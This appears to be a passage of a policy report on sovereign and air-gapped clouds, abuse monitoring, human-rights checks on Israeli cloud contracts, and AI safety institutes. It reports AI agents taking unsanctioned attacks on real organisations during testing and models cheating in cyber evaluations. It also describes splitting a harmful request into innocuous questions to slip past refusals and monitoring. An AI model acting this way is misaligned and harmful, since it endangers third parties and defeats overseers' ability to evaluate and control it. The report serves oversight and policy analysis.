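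Surveillance is much harder to recognise. Suppose an analyst gives a model 40 phone numbers and asks which of them were near a certain square at six o'clock. The query could be the same whether the analyst is investigating a bombing or a demonstration. Only someone who knows the case could tell the difference, and an engineer with security clearance who did know might not be allowed to tell managers without it. OpenAI would then have to decide whether to end a contract over evidence that most of its executives could not see.

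Outside evidence can help enforce these limits. In 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit after journalists reported on what the unit was doing. A domestic inspector with access to the files would be more reliable than a leak, so OpenAI's condition that someone must be able to oversee each deployment may matter more than its list of forbidden uses. Many countries have no such inspector, and OpenAI would have to turn away their intelligence services if it applied the condition literally.

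## Sovereign and disconnected clouds from Microsoft, Google and Amazon

OpenAI delivers its models to the Pentagon over a cloud so that it can run filters and look for breaches. Many foreign governments instead want a system that no American company or official can read or switch off. Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) all sell products meant to provide this. The more a product separates the buyer from the supplier, the less likely the supplier is to notice someone using it to plan an attack.

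### From a regional cloud to a sealed room

A regional cloud is the least separate kind. The supplier runs much the same service as elsewhere, but with local data centres and staff. AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026, starting with a site in Brandenburg. *AWS Sovereign Cloud*, by Fröhlich and Söldner, reports that a company under German law runs it with staff based only in the EU, and that AWS plans to invest €7.8 billion by 2040. According to Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud puts data, operations, and oversight inside the EU*, AWS designed the cloud to work independently of its other regions and says it could keep running if connections were cut.

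In a partner-operated cloud, a local company runs the supplier's software. Microsoft calls this a National Partner Cloud. *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud Models*, a training guide, lists it as the third of three types. Germany's Delos Cloud, which SAP chose for OpenAI's models, is one example.

A government can also host the supplier's machines in its own building. With AWS AI Factories, the customer provides the space and electricity, and AWS installs the chips, usually within three to six months, and runs them. AWS lets customers require local personnel to have a particular nationality or security clearance, but only AWS staff may operate the infrastructure. The machines stay connected to a "parent" AWS region, and customers manage them through that region's website.

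Air-gapped products are the most isolated of these clouds. Google describes its version as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity" (*Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks*). Microsoft introduced its own in February 2026. Customers can use it to run Azure software, email and, through a service called Foundry Local, AI models without any cloud connection (Phillips, 2026, *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud adds governance, productivity and support for large AI models*).

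The buyer of a disconnected cloud does not always control it. Google Cloud offers Gemini in its air-gapped product only as a "Google-Operated Solution". A ministry using it sends questions through an interface and is not allowed to download any part of the model. Google therefore has a role in operating the system, even though the system has no link to Google's headquarters.

### What each product includes

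The table compares four products. "Not stated" means that the supplier's product pages and service terms do not settle the point, although a customer's contract might.

| | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | AWS AI Factories | Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped | Microsoft Foundry Local, disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Amazon's Nova Pro and Nova Lite; no Claude | Open and closed models by arrangement with developers; names not stated | Gemini; version not stated | Microsoft's catalogue or the customer's own; large models for "qualified customers" |
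| Content filters | Customer can add and adjust a filter on one of two interfaces | Not stated | Adjustable where Google permits | None described |
| Abuse monitoring | Automated; AWS may store or review some traffic | Not stated | No data link to Google; left to the customer | None described |
| Encryption keys | Customer can manage them for many services | Customer can keep them outside AWS | Not stated | Not stated; customer controls data and hardware |
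| Safety updates | AWS runs the service | AWS runs the service | Google runs the Gemini service; no deadline stated | Microsoft supports updates; no deadline stated |
| Power to suspend | Yes | Not stated, but only AWS can operate it | In the contract, but with no remote link | Not stated; no remote link |

European buyers give up a lot of capability for this independence. AWS's *Regional availability by models* lists Nova Pro and Nova Lite for the German sovereign region, but none of Anthropic's Claude models. In May 2026 AWS promised to add Nova 2 Lite and open-weight models from Mistral and OpenAI "in the coming months". By November the list still did not include Nova 2 Lite or any Mistral model for the region.

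Even the ordinary AWS cloud can't guarantee that questions to the strongest models will be processed in Europe. A ministry using its Frankfurt region can have AWS process questions to Claude Opus 5.5 within Europe. For Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, AWS offers European regions only "global" routing, which means that questions may be processed in a data centre on another continent.

The US government has had better access. In *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025), AWS announced that Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5, a version of Claude for government, was available in a cloud region for secret work. It is not public whether any foreign government has an equivalent.

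A buyer of Google Cloud's air-gapped product may not know which models it will get until it negotiates. *Available Generative AI models*, the product's public list, names only two models, both of which turn text into numbers for searching. Gemini's test results and safeguards differ between versions, so a ministry would need its contract to name the exact version to know which results applied.

Of the three companies, Microsoft leaves the most responsibility for safety controls to the customer. Its *What is Foundry Local on Azure Local?* describes a preview version, available on request, that can run models from the customer's own collection. The document covers logins and encrypted connections but mentions no content filter or abuse monitoring. A ministry could presumably load an open model that its engineers had already modified to stop refusing harmful requests.

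AWS sells a filter called Bedrock Guardrails, but according to AWS's *Supported Regions and models for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, it does not cover requests sent through the interface to Mantle, AWS's newest engine for running models. AWS promotes Mantle by promising that AWS staff can never see questions or answers. A ministry that chose Mantle for its privacy would need another filter.

Google's ordinary cloud has some filters that customers cannot turn off, including one for child sexual abuse material. The terms for its air-gapped cloud say only that customers may change filters where the service permits it and are then solely responsible for the output.

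Google may suspend the air-gapped service immediately if it suspects that a customer is using Gemini to build a competing model or has opened the service to people under 18, or if the customer fails to protect the model properly. Google's Prohibited Use Policy also bans dangerous uses, but the suspension terms do not allow Google to act immediately on that ground. It would have to rely on the customer's main agreement.

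### One attack, two clouds

Suppose an intruder steals a login from an energy ministry and wants to cause a blackout in a neighbouring country. A model would probably refuse a request for a plan, so over a week the intruder instead asks five questions that could each come from a maintenance engineer. They cover protective equipment on power lines, the software engineers use to maintain it, and the alarms operators see.

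**In the ordinary cloud,** the ministry uses Claude Fable 5 through Google Cloud. Claude's own training is the first check, but it may not help because each question looks harmless. Google also logs every question and answer for this model and keeps them for up to 30 days, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. Google and Anthropic both run automated tools on the logs, and these tools might connect the five questions. A Google employee may then read the flagged questions and contact the ministry, which could discover the stolen login. If the ministry did nothing, Google could suspend its access.

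**In the air-gapped cloud**, the ministry uses Gemini in a sealed room. Gemini's trained refusals and any filters the ministry has left on still work, but the ministry would have to connect the five questions itself. Google's terms require access logs and intrusion detection to protect the software and the model from copying or tampering. They do not require anyone, including whoever runs the machines for Google, to review what users ask.

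The air gap provides one protection that the ordinary cloud lacks, because someone on another continent who steals a password cannot reach the network to use it. The remaining threats are mostly people who already have access, such as a disgruntled engineer or a minister who ordered the attack. The ministry's security staff may well catch the engineer, but they are unlikely to report the minister to Google.

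New ways to get around a model's refusals are another problem, because someone has to bring each fix into the disconnected system. Customers who run Google's air-gapped software themselves must install each new release within 30 days of notice. That deadline does not cover Gemini, because Google operates it, and the terms set no other deadline for updating it.

Ordinary clouds also vary more than this example suggests. By default, Google does not log questions to most Gemini models for abuse monitoring if the customer has negotiated a master agreement, as a large government is likely to have done. For Fable 5, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for storing all traffic for 30 days, and AWS staff may review it, but AWS does not share it with Anthropic. Google requires customers to share their Fable 5 traffic with Anthropic.

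### Why Europeans want out of reach

European governments worry about American access to their data and about losing the service. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data that an American company controls, even if it is stored abroad. Keeping data in Brandenburg does not remove that risk if the parent company in Seattle can access it. CCS Insight's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud Launch* notes that buyers are asking whether a foreign-owned cloud can offer practical limits on "legal reach, operational control and auditability", as well as policy promises.

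The June 2026 order that shut down Fable 5 made the second worry much more concrete. A tax office could wait 18 days for the model to return, but a hospital network or an air-defence command might not be able to.

The suppliers have answered the first worry mainly with engineering. AWS says its servers give staff no way to log in or read a customer's data in memory. Customers can also keep their encryption keys outside AWS. If these designs work as described and the American government demanded stored files, AWS could only hand over files it cannot decrypt. This protects customers much better than a promise to fight the demand in court.

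However, the promise of "zero operator access" has exceptions for AWS's abuse monitoring. AWS may store and review suspected child abuse material, and it keeps Fable 5 traffic for most customers. Customers' own encryption keys do not cover Google's abuse logs either. A foreign ministry could therefore encrypt its archive with keys that Google does not hold, and Google could still decrypt a month of the ministry's most sensitive questions.

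Commitments against a cut-off differ more. The European Sovereign Cloud's separate systems and staff would help in an emergency, but AWS still owns it, and an American order could stop AWS from supplying updates or new chips. An AI Factory is more exposed, because a ministry would own the building but only AWS may run the machines inside. One attached to the German region would be safer than one attached to a region in Virginia. Amazon offers AI Factories to European Sovereign Cloud customers who want more isolation, according to *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe*.

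Techzine's *Microsoft Azure Local, 365 Local generally available* contrasts AWS's attempt to be as European as possible with Microsoft's offline software. Offline software is the stronger defence against a sudden shutdown because it is already on the customer's machines. Microsoft also promises to support its local email and document servers until at least 2035. An American order could end that support, but the decline would be gradual, and a ministry would have time to find a replacement.

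Google's air-gapped product should also keep working if its connection is cut. If the contract ends, though, the customer must stop using Gemini and delete it. A government could refuse and keep the machines running, but it would break the contract and might have to run them without Google's operators.

A regional cloud is probably independent enough for tax letters and school timetables, and it keeps some of the supplier's checks. The case for an air gap is strongest in defence and emergency services, where a sudden loss of service could lead to deaths. Some of those agencies could also do the most damage with an unmonitored model.

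### Monitoring without reading

Anthropic and OpenAI have each designed a way to look for misuse without their staff reading a customer's questions. Both start from the problem of the five questions. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic argues that it is not enough to analyse each exchange separately and then delete it. Sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several accounts, so the exchanges have to be kept long enough to compare them.

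Under Anthropic's scheme, announced in September 2026, the data can stay in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems scan recent traffic for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen logins. They send any alerts to the customer, and no Anthropic employee needs to review them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* says the customer must provide staff to handle the alerts.

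OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, also sends full alerts to the customer. But OpenAI receives a short signal, without the text, giving the type and severity of the suspected misuse, and may use it to decide whether to restrict the account. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds that customers can share the text if they want to appeal. Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception, because US law requires OpenAI to report them.

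This difference matters when the customer is a government. Anthropic's scheme suits the energy ministry with the stolen login, since the ministry wants to catch the intruder. If the ministry itself were planning the blackout, Anthropic's alert would go to the people responsible. OpenAI would learn that something was wrong, but in other cases it might suspend a legitimate cyber-defence team because of a label such as "severe cyber misuse", without having seen the team's work.

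Neither design seems aimed at an interior ministry's search for protest organisers. Anthropic's published examples concern weapons, hacking and stolen logins.

The schemes are also new and could change. AWS exempts eligible customers from storage of their Fable traffic only until 31 December 2026. After that, it will keep the traffic for up to 30 days, but it plans to let these customers hold the keys and choose the storage. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw its no-storage option for particular models, so a government that relies on the option today may not get it with the next model.

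Most importantly, both schemes are for models that a supplier or its cloud partner hosts. They address the fear that Americans could see European data but do nothing about the risk of a cut-off.

### A monitor run by the host state

The same idea could work in an air-gapped data centre if the host state ran the monitoring. The supplier would provide the detection software with the model. The logs would stay in the building, and alerts would go to an inspector outside the ministry, perhaps in the data-protection authority or a parliamentary oversight office. Each month, the inspector would send the supplier the number of serious alerts in each category, with no names or text.

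In the energy ministry's case, the inspector would see the five questions together and could ask whose login was used. If the minister had ordered the attack, the inspector would need the legal power to stop the work and the courage to use it. The supplier would know about the serious alert and could ask what the inspector had done about it. Microsoft's assurance agreement with G42 is a precedent for involving states in such promises.

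The contract could address the buyer's fear of a cut-off separately, by letting the supplier withdraw a model only after a year's notice, or sooner if a court in the host country approved. The buyer could then plan for a replacement, and the supplier would still have some power over a customer that ignored its inspector. No contract could stop the US government from banning future updates, but the buyer would not suddenly lose a working model.

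One practical objection is that few countries have inspectors with both a security clearance and the skills to judge a suspicious question about virology. Another is that a ministry that holds the detection software can study it and learn what it misses. Confidential computing, which Google already includes in its Gemini packages, could make studying the software harder.

The political objection is more serious, because an inspector whom the president can dismiss would be of little use against the president's security service. In Germany or Estonia, monitoring by the host state might well be better than monitoring by an American company, because the inspector would answer to the same public as the ministry. Where no independent inspector exists, a supplier that wants its limits enforced should keep its most capable models on a connected service, even if it loses the sale.

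## Human-rights checks and two Israeli cloud contracts

A supplier that cannot monitor a government after a sale can still investigate it beforehand and decline to sell. Human-rights due diligence is a company's process for finding, preventing and answering for harm to people linked to its sales. Microsoft and Google say their due diligence follows United Nations standards. Microsoft sold cloud storage to the Israeli military on its standard terms, and in 2025 cut off part of the service over the surveillance of Palestinians. But Google and Amazon reportedly signed a contract, known as Project Nimbus, that forbids them from cutting off service in this way.

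### What the United Nations asks of a seller

Technology companies usually cite the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). Under the principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by businesses, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and victims should have access to a remedy. The companies' responsibility applies even where local law permits an abuse, which makes the principles stricter than Nvidia's ban on "illegal surveillance". However, they are not a treaty, so no court enforces them directly.

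Suppose the interior ministry from the earlier examples wants to rent storage and a language model to search phone records for likely protest organisers. The principles would ask five things of the supplier:

1. Assess the risk. The supplier should find out who could be hurt and how badly, if possible by talking to those people or their representatives.
2. Prevent the harm. It might refuse the sale, or agree to store tax records but not to provide a model for the police.
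3. Use its leverage, meaning its ability to change what the ministry does. If it has too little, it should try to gain more. If that fails, it should consider leaving, after weighing whether its departure would also hurt people.
4. Disclose what it did, in enough detail for outsiders to judge, although it may protect legitimate commercial secrets.
5. Help to provide a remedy if it caused the harm or contributed to it.

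A supplier may be linked to an abuse through its customer without having caused or contributed to it. Under the principles, it should then use its leverage, but it is not expected to provide a remedy. Its obligations therefore depend on how directly it is involved in the harm.

Nvidia is often two or three contracts away from the ministry, so its most useful check comes before the sale. But if its engineers helped design the phone-record system, it would be much more directly involved in the harm.

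A cloud company stores the records and runs the searches on its own machines every day, and it can usually stop doing so. It chose to supply the system, even if it has promised not to look at the files or, with a disconnected cloud, is unable to.

The model's developer may be even closer, because its product could be used to pick the names. OpenAI and Anthropic already ban some of this work, and a developer can also train a model to refuse it.

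### The phone calls in the Netherlands

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence agency, had been storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) says the unit had concluded that its own computers could not hold the calls of an entire population. By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, enough for about 200 million hours of audio at 128 kilobits a second. It is unclear whether all of the data belonged to Unit 8200, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026). Intelligence sources told the Guardian that officers had used the recordings to prepare air strikes in Gaza.

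Globes' *Israel uses Microsoft Azure to spy on Palestinians* reported that Microsoft said it had not known how the unit was using Azure. The company had already investigated its work for the Israeli military. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) said that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. It added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on clouds run by other companies.

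After the August reports, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft therefore disabled certain storage and AI subscriptions. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company's standard terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, so it did not need a new rule. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

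The suspension may not have reduced the surveillance. Berger cites Israeli press reports in which military officials said the unit had expected the move, backed up its data and lost no operational capability. Sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon. Microsoft ended its part in the programme, in line with the Guiding Principles, but this would help Palestinians only if the next supplier also refused to take part.

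### What Microsoft did not see

The reviewers relied on Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Neither Microsoft nor its lawyers opened the ministry's files. Smith described this as a principle, because customers would not trust a cloud provider that read their data whenever someone accused them of something. He acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments.

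But privacy doesn't fully explain why the first review found nothing. The evidence that supported the Guardian's account in September was storage and AI usage in Microsoft's own business records. The unit had reportedly been using Azure since 2022, so much of that evidence was presumably available in May. Either the first reviewers did not know what to look for, or people who knew did not tell them.

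Microsoft has investigated the second possibility. It examined whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open enough with headquarters about the ministry's activities, according to a Globes report cited by The Decoder. The subsidiary's head, Alon Haimovich, stepped down in May 2026 after the investigation. Several managers responsible for governance reportedly left too, and Microsoft's French subsidiary took over temporarily. The Guardian had reported that Unit 8200 used a "customised and segregated area" of Azure, so some Microsoft employees probably knew the customer was unusual, even if they did not know what it was storing. Microsoft says its chief executive, Satya Nadella, was not told what kind of data the unit intended to store.

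In June 2026 the company published a final account, Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. It confirmed the September findings and announced five changes:

- a better human-rights review before Microsoft signs national-security contracts
- a review of how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States
- periodic reviews of its policies as projects or political conditions change
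- more guidance for employees on acceptable use
- a channel through which employees can report concerns, anonymously if they wish

The work on security clearances may be the most important. An employee with an Israeli clearance might know what a military unit is doing but be legally barred from telling a manager in Seattle. Microsoft says it will follow each country's clearance laws, so it can clarify what employees may report but cannot remove the conflict. If Microsoft cannot get the information it needs, the cautious choice is to sell less to that unit.

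The summary does not specify what result would make Microsoft turn down a contract. It also offers no remedy to the people whose calls the unit recorded, even though remedy is part of the Guiding Principles. Microsoft might reply that it did not cause or contribute to any harm, but its summary does not address whether it did.

Rights groups wanted Microsoft to go much further. In a joint letter published by Human Rights Watch (2025), they asked it to suspend all business that was contributing to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies. In May 2026 EFF, an American digital-rights group, and four other organisations asked Microsoft to release the investigation's findings. Microsoft's summary of them is only a few pages long.

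### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon won the $1.2 billion Nimbus contract in 2021 to provide cloud and AI services to the Israeli state for an initial seven years. Customers include the defence ministry and the armed forces, according to The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024).

The contract is secret. Most of what outsiders know about its restrictions comes from leaked Israeli finance ministry documents, which include a final version of the contract, according to a +972 Magazine article that The Wire republished in 2025. The article reports three unusual terms:

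- Israel may use any service it likes, provided it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology.
- Google and Amazon may not restrict Israel's use, even if it violates their terms of service or they later change their policies. If they do, they face legal action and heavy financial penalties.
- If a foreign court orders either company to hand over Israeli data and keep quiet about it, the company must warn Israel with a coded payment. The amount is based on the country's dialling code, so 1,000 shekels would mean the United States and 3,900 would mean Italy. If even that would reveal too much, the company must pay 100,000 shekels.

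Israel would learn from the coded payments that a foreign authority had obtained its records, which would weaken one of the few outside checks on a government's use of the cloud.

Google knew about many of the risks before it signed. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes an internal report warning that Google's services could facilitate human-rights violations, including in the West Bank. The report said Google would have "very limited visibility" into what its customers did, and no right to restrict what the defence ministry moved to the cloud. A second report, written after Google won the contract, said that Israel could extend it to as long as 23 years and that Google would have little ability to leave. Google had also estimated that the Israeli cloud could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, including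 sales to private companies.

Google hired Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a human-rights consultancy, to examine the deal. BSR recommended that Google not sell AI and machine learning to the Israeli military. BSR also advised Google to check that customers were using the services as intended, Deccan Herald reports. In 2022, however, The Intercept found that Google had made its full range of AI tools available to Israeli state customers, including the defence ministry.

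If that is right, Google's due diligence failed at the decision stage. The assessment identified the danger early and made a specific recommendation, which Google apparently did not follow. Google's staff had also recommended getting further assurances from Israel, but whether the company obtained any is not public.

As part of the deal, Google also agreed to set up a "Classified Team" of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive information they could not share with the rest of the company. Microsoft, by contrast, is now trying to manage this kind of secrecy in its own business.

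### The companies' replies

Google calls the accusations false. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts*, it said that a request for proposals "does not reflect a final contract" and that it would never evade its legal obligations. It maintains that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern Nimbus. The leak reportedly included the finalised contract as well as tender documents, which would weaken Google's point about the request for proposals. Asked soon after the award whether the companies could end the service, an Israeli finance ministry lawyer said that under the tender they could not.

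Google has also said that Nimbus is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work related to weapons or intelligence. Its internal reports partly support this, according to The Intercept. They describe Nimbus as covering unclassified work for the defence ministry and Shin Bet, the domestic security service, while a separate contract, Natrolite, covers classified work. Google did not answer questions about its role in Natrolite. Unclassified work can still be harmful, since an army could treat a database of ordinary people's movements as routine administration.

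Amazon told Engadget that it respects its customers' privacy and does not "have visibility into their workloads". It denied having any process for getting around its confidentiality obligations. Israel's finance ministry called the suggestion that it makes companies break the law "baseless", but confirmed that both suppliers have strict contractual obligations that protect Israel's vital interests.

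The evidence does not show exactly what Google and Amazon signed, but the Israeli statements are more consistent with the leaked terms than with Google's description of an ordinary contract.

Amazon's position has since become harder to defend. In November 2026, Perspektif's *İsrail'in Filistinlileri İzlemek İçin Amazon'un Bulut Sistemini Kullandığı Ortaya Çıktı* summarised new documents obtained by the Guardian, which indicate that the Israeli army transferred 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud to track Palestinians with facial recognition. If Amazon concluded that this broke its acceptable use policy, the reported Nimbus terms would forbid it from responding as Microsoft did.

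### Why only Microsoft could stop

Microsoft was no better than its competitors at detecting abuse, but it could act because the ministry had accepted its standard terms, which banned mass surveillance and let Microsoft disable services. Under Nimbus, the Israeli contract reportedly overrides the companies' terms, and only Israeli courts have jurisdiction.

The location of the data may have mattered too. The recordings were in the Netherlands, outside Israel's physical control, but Google and Amazon built data centres in Israel for Nimbus. An Israeli court could presumably enforce an order much more easily at those centres.

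Israeli officials wanted this protection because they expected employees, shareholders and foreign courts to pressure the suppliers. Engadget cites the Guardian's report that Microsoft lost the Nimbus bid partly because it refused some of Israel's terms. Since then, Israeli defence units have moved much of their cloud computing to Google and Amazon. The ministry reportedly wants to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of 2026 on a smaller scale, mainly for simpler products such as desktop software.

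Microsoft therefore kept its leverage but lost business to competitors that gave theirs up. One company can do little about this alone. The US government could help by refusing export-promotion support for any contract that bars a supplier from suspending a service over serious abuse. American companies could then refuse such a clause without losing the sale to an American competitor, at least where buyers value that support.

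Governments have a legitimate interest in preventing sudden cut-offs, and Berger warns that security agencies may avoid private suppliers if suspensions become common. But Microsoft disabled only some of the ministry's services and gave Israeli officials a chance to show that their use complied with the terms. A contract could similarly limit suspensions to specified services and severe abuses, and require a hearing first unless lives were at immediate risk. That would protect hospitals and air defence from losing service in a political dispute without guaranteeing service to a mass-surveillance programme.

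### Can a company police a general-purpose product?

Suppliers argue that they cannot be responsible for every use of a general product. They cannot easily tell intercepted calls from hospital scans, especially if the customer has encrypted both. In its May 2025 statement, Microsoft said that armies usually run surveillance on their own software or on products from defence companies, and that it had not supplied any such software to Israel. Berger asks whether Microsoft, if it objects to a surveillance programme that uses Azure, should also worry about intelligence officers who write their reports in Word.

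This argument is persuasive against requiring suppliers to inspect everything their customers store. Microsoft would need an enormous staff to read it all, and few people would want that. But due diligence starts with who the customer is and how severe the possible harm could be, and a supplier can learn a lot about both without opening a file. When an intelligence agency that intercepts phone calls wants a segregated area for thousands of terabytes of data, the sales team has good reason to ask what the agency plans to store there.

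The answer to Berger's question about Word probably depends on how much the supplier contributes. Microsoft does not adapt Word for each intelligence unit, and withdrawing it would hardly slow a surveillance programme. Custom storage and automatic translation of millions of calls contribute much more, because the unit reportedly turned to Microsoft when it could not manage the volume itself. BSR made a workable distinction when it advised Google to withhold AI from the military, since Google could still have sold storage to the tax authority.

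EFF argues that limited visibility makes checks before a sale more necessary, because a supplier that waits for a leak will act only after the harm has happened. The argument is even stronger for chips and open-weight models, because suppliers usually cannot withdraw them.

EFF also wants Google and Amazon to promise to suspend or restrict services wherever there is a credible risk of serious harm, even without definitive proof. That standard seems right for new sales of sensitive services, but it is riskier for a system that a government already relies on, because a credible accusation can still be wrong. Microsoft took a reasonable middle course in September 2025, when it had evidence for parts of the allegations and acted before finishing its review.

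### What the suppliers publish

The table compares the public commitments of six suppliers with what is known about their checks on government customers.

| Company | Main public commitment | Known checks on government customers |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Human-rights policy and "Trustworthy AI" terms, which its paid software licence cites | Checks in the Megaspeed case concerned smuggling |
| Microsoft | UN Guiding Principles; ban on mass surveillance of civilians | Two reviews of its Israeli military business; published summaries |
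| Google | UN Guiding Principles; its own AI Principles | Internal reports and BSR's review of Nimbus; known through leaks |
| Amazon | Responsible AI framework; acceptable use policy | Did not reply to EFF's letters about Nimbus |
| OpenAI | Red lines in its Model Spec; principles for national security partnerships | Considers rights and oversight; shares its precedents only inside the company |
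| Anthropic | Usage policy; criteria for government exceptions | Considers an agency's legal powers and oversight; names no countries |

Microsoft's June 2026 summary is the closest thing to a published result in either Israeli case. But the investigation it describes began about three years after the unit reportedly started storing calls, and it concerned an ordinary cloud service, not a sovereign AI project. Microsoft has also published executive summaries of a human-rights assessment of generative AI and of its most serious human-rights risks in general. These are useful background, but a citizen of the UAE cannot learn from them what Microsoft concluded about selling to Abu Dhabi.

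Google assessed a sovereign cloud sale before signing, as the Guiding Principles recommend, but kept the result secret. According to EFF, by April 2026 Google had repeatedly promised to answer the group's questions about Nimbus but had taken no meaningful action. EFF asked both Nimbus suppliers to publish an independent assessment. OpenAI's announcements of Stargate UAE did not include one either, although that project raises many of the same questions.

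A useful summary could be short and omit military details. It would state the main risks, any services the supplier had decided to withhold, and whether the supplier could suspend the customer for abuse. If Google had published only the last of these in 2021, the public would have known about the most important problem with Nimbus before the system was running.

### Shareholders, courts and the EU directive

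Some investors have tried to force more disclosure. In a 2025 shareholder proposal, they asked Alphabet, Google's parent company, for an independent audit of how it determines whether customers' surveillance, censorship or military uses contribute to human-rights harm in conflict zones. The board recommended voting against it, citing the company's existing oversight, the UN Guiding Principles and Google's AI Principles, which no longer included the pledges on weapons and surveillance. Alphabet's founders held a majority of the votes, so other shareholders could not pass the proposal without them.

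Court cases are also difficult. Legal experts told The Intercept in 2025 that there was essentially no precedent on whether supplying software to an army that commits atrocities makes the supplier complicit. American courts had narrowed the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue over some violations of international law, and had dismissed claims against companies that did business with apartheid South Africa. The cement company Lafarge pleaded guilty in the United States over its dealings with armed groups in Syria, but it had paid them, and payments are much easier to prove than the effect of a cloud service.

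A future case might depend on whether the supplier knew, or should have known, that its customer was using the product for serious crimes. Google's internal warnings could then become evidence against it, which gives companies a bad incentive to avoid writing honest assessments. Andreas Schüller, a lawyer at the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, argues that ignoring a growing risk also increases a company's liability, but executives may still prefer to have fewer documents that a court could read.

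Compulsory assessments would reduce that incentive, and the European Union has moved towards requiring them. Its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 requires large companies to identify and address human-rights and environmental harm. Amendments agreed in December 2025 and adopted in early 2026 greatly narrowed the directive. It will apply from July 2029 to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in annual turnover, and to foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion in turnover inside the EU. The amendments also removed the EU-wide rules on civil liability, which leaves compensation claims to national law, and capped fines at 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

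Microsoft, Google and Amazon are large enough for the directive to cover them, but it deals mainly with a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its suppliers. Of the businesses that handle a product after it is made, it covers only those that distribute, transport or store it for the company, so it generally does not cover what a customer does with the product. As currently worded, it gives clearer protection to the factory workers who assemble a server than to people whose phone calls an army stores on it. A lawyer could argue that running servers in the Netherlands is part of Microsoft's own operations, but no court has tested that. The Wire reports that the Israeli officials who drafted Nimbus were worried about lawsuits under European laws.

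## National AI safety institutes as testers of supplied models

Human-rights checks help a supplier assess its customer, but the customer also needs to know what the product can do. Many governments have an AI safety institute that could help them find out. These state-backed organisations test advanced AI models and study their risks. Britain set up the first in November 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute (AISI). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten other countries. But even AISI, one of the best equipped, cannot make a company hand over a model or wait for test results.

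### What an evaluator needs

Suppose the health ministry from the earlier examples wants to buy a hosted model for its epidemiologists. It asks its national institute whether the model could help someone make a virus more dangerous.

To measure a model's dangerous capabilities, the institute needs a version without safeguards. With an ordinary account, refusals would hide those capabilities, and the supplier might suspend the account for repeated questions about pathogens. The institute also needs to test the safeguards by attacking them, preferably with some knowledge of how they are built.

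AISI has had both kinds of access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the access AISI received from May 2025 to test the company's protections against biological misuse. OpenAI supplied models with certain guardrails removed, prototypes of new safeguards, its internal guidance on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for abuse. It also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and in response OpenAI changed its products, its enforcement and the training of some filters. CyberScoop reports that companies also gave American and British government testers access to training data.

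A model without safeguards is dangerous to test, so the institute also needs secure computing. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber test. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's. AISI later investigated why one of them, Mythos 5, had pursued an attack on other people's software supply chain. In October it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Because this happened at AISI, a new institute with only a few engineers should probably not ask for the same models until it can run them safely.

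Skilled staff may be harder to obtain than computers. AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, and it pays them less than private companies do. Researchers have to check how a model reached its answers as well as run a standard set of questions, because AISI found that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. AISI also found that models can do more when testers let them use more computing power, so an institute with a small budget could stop a test too early and wrongly conclude that the model was harmless.

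Finally, someone must have the power to delay a deployment if the results are bad or late. Delaying a model's public release would take legislation in most countries, but a government can delay its own use much more easily, by stating in the purchase contract that the service will not start until the institute has reported.

### Britain's voluntary access

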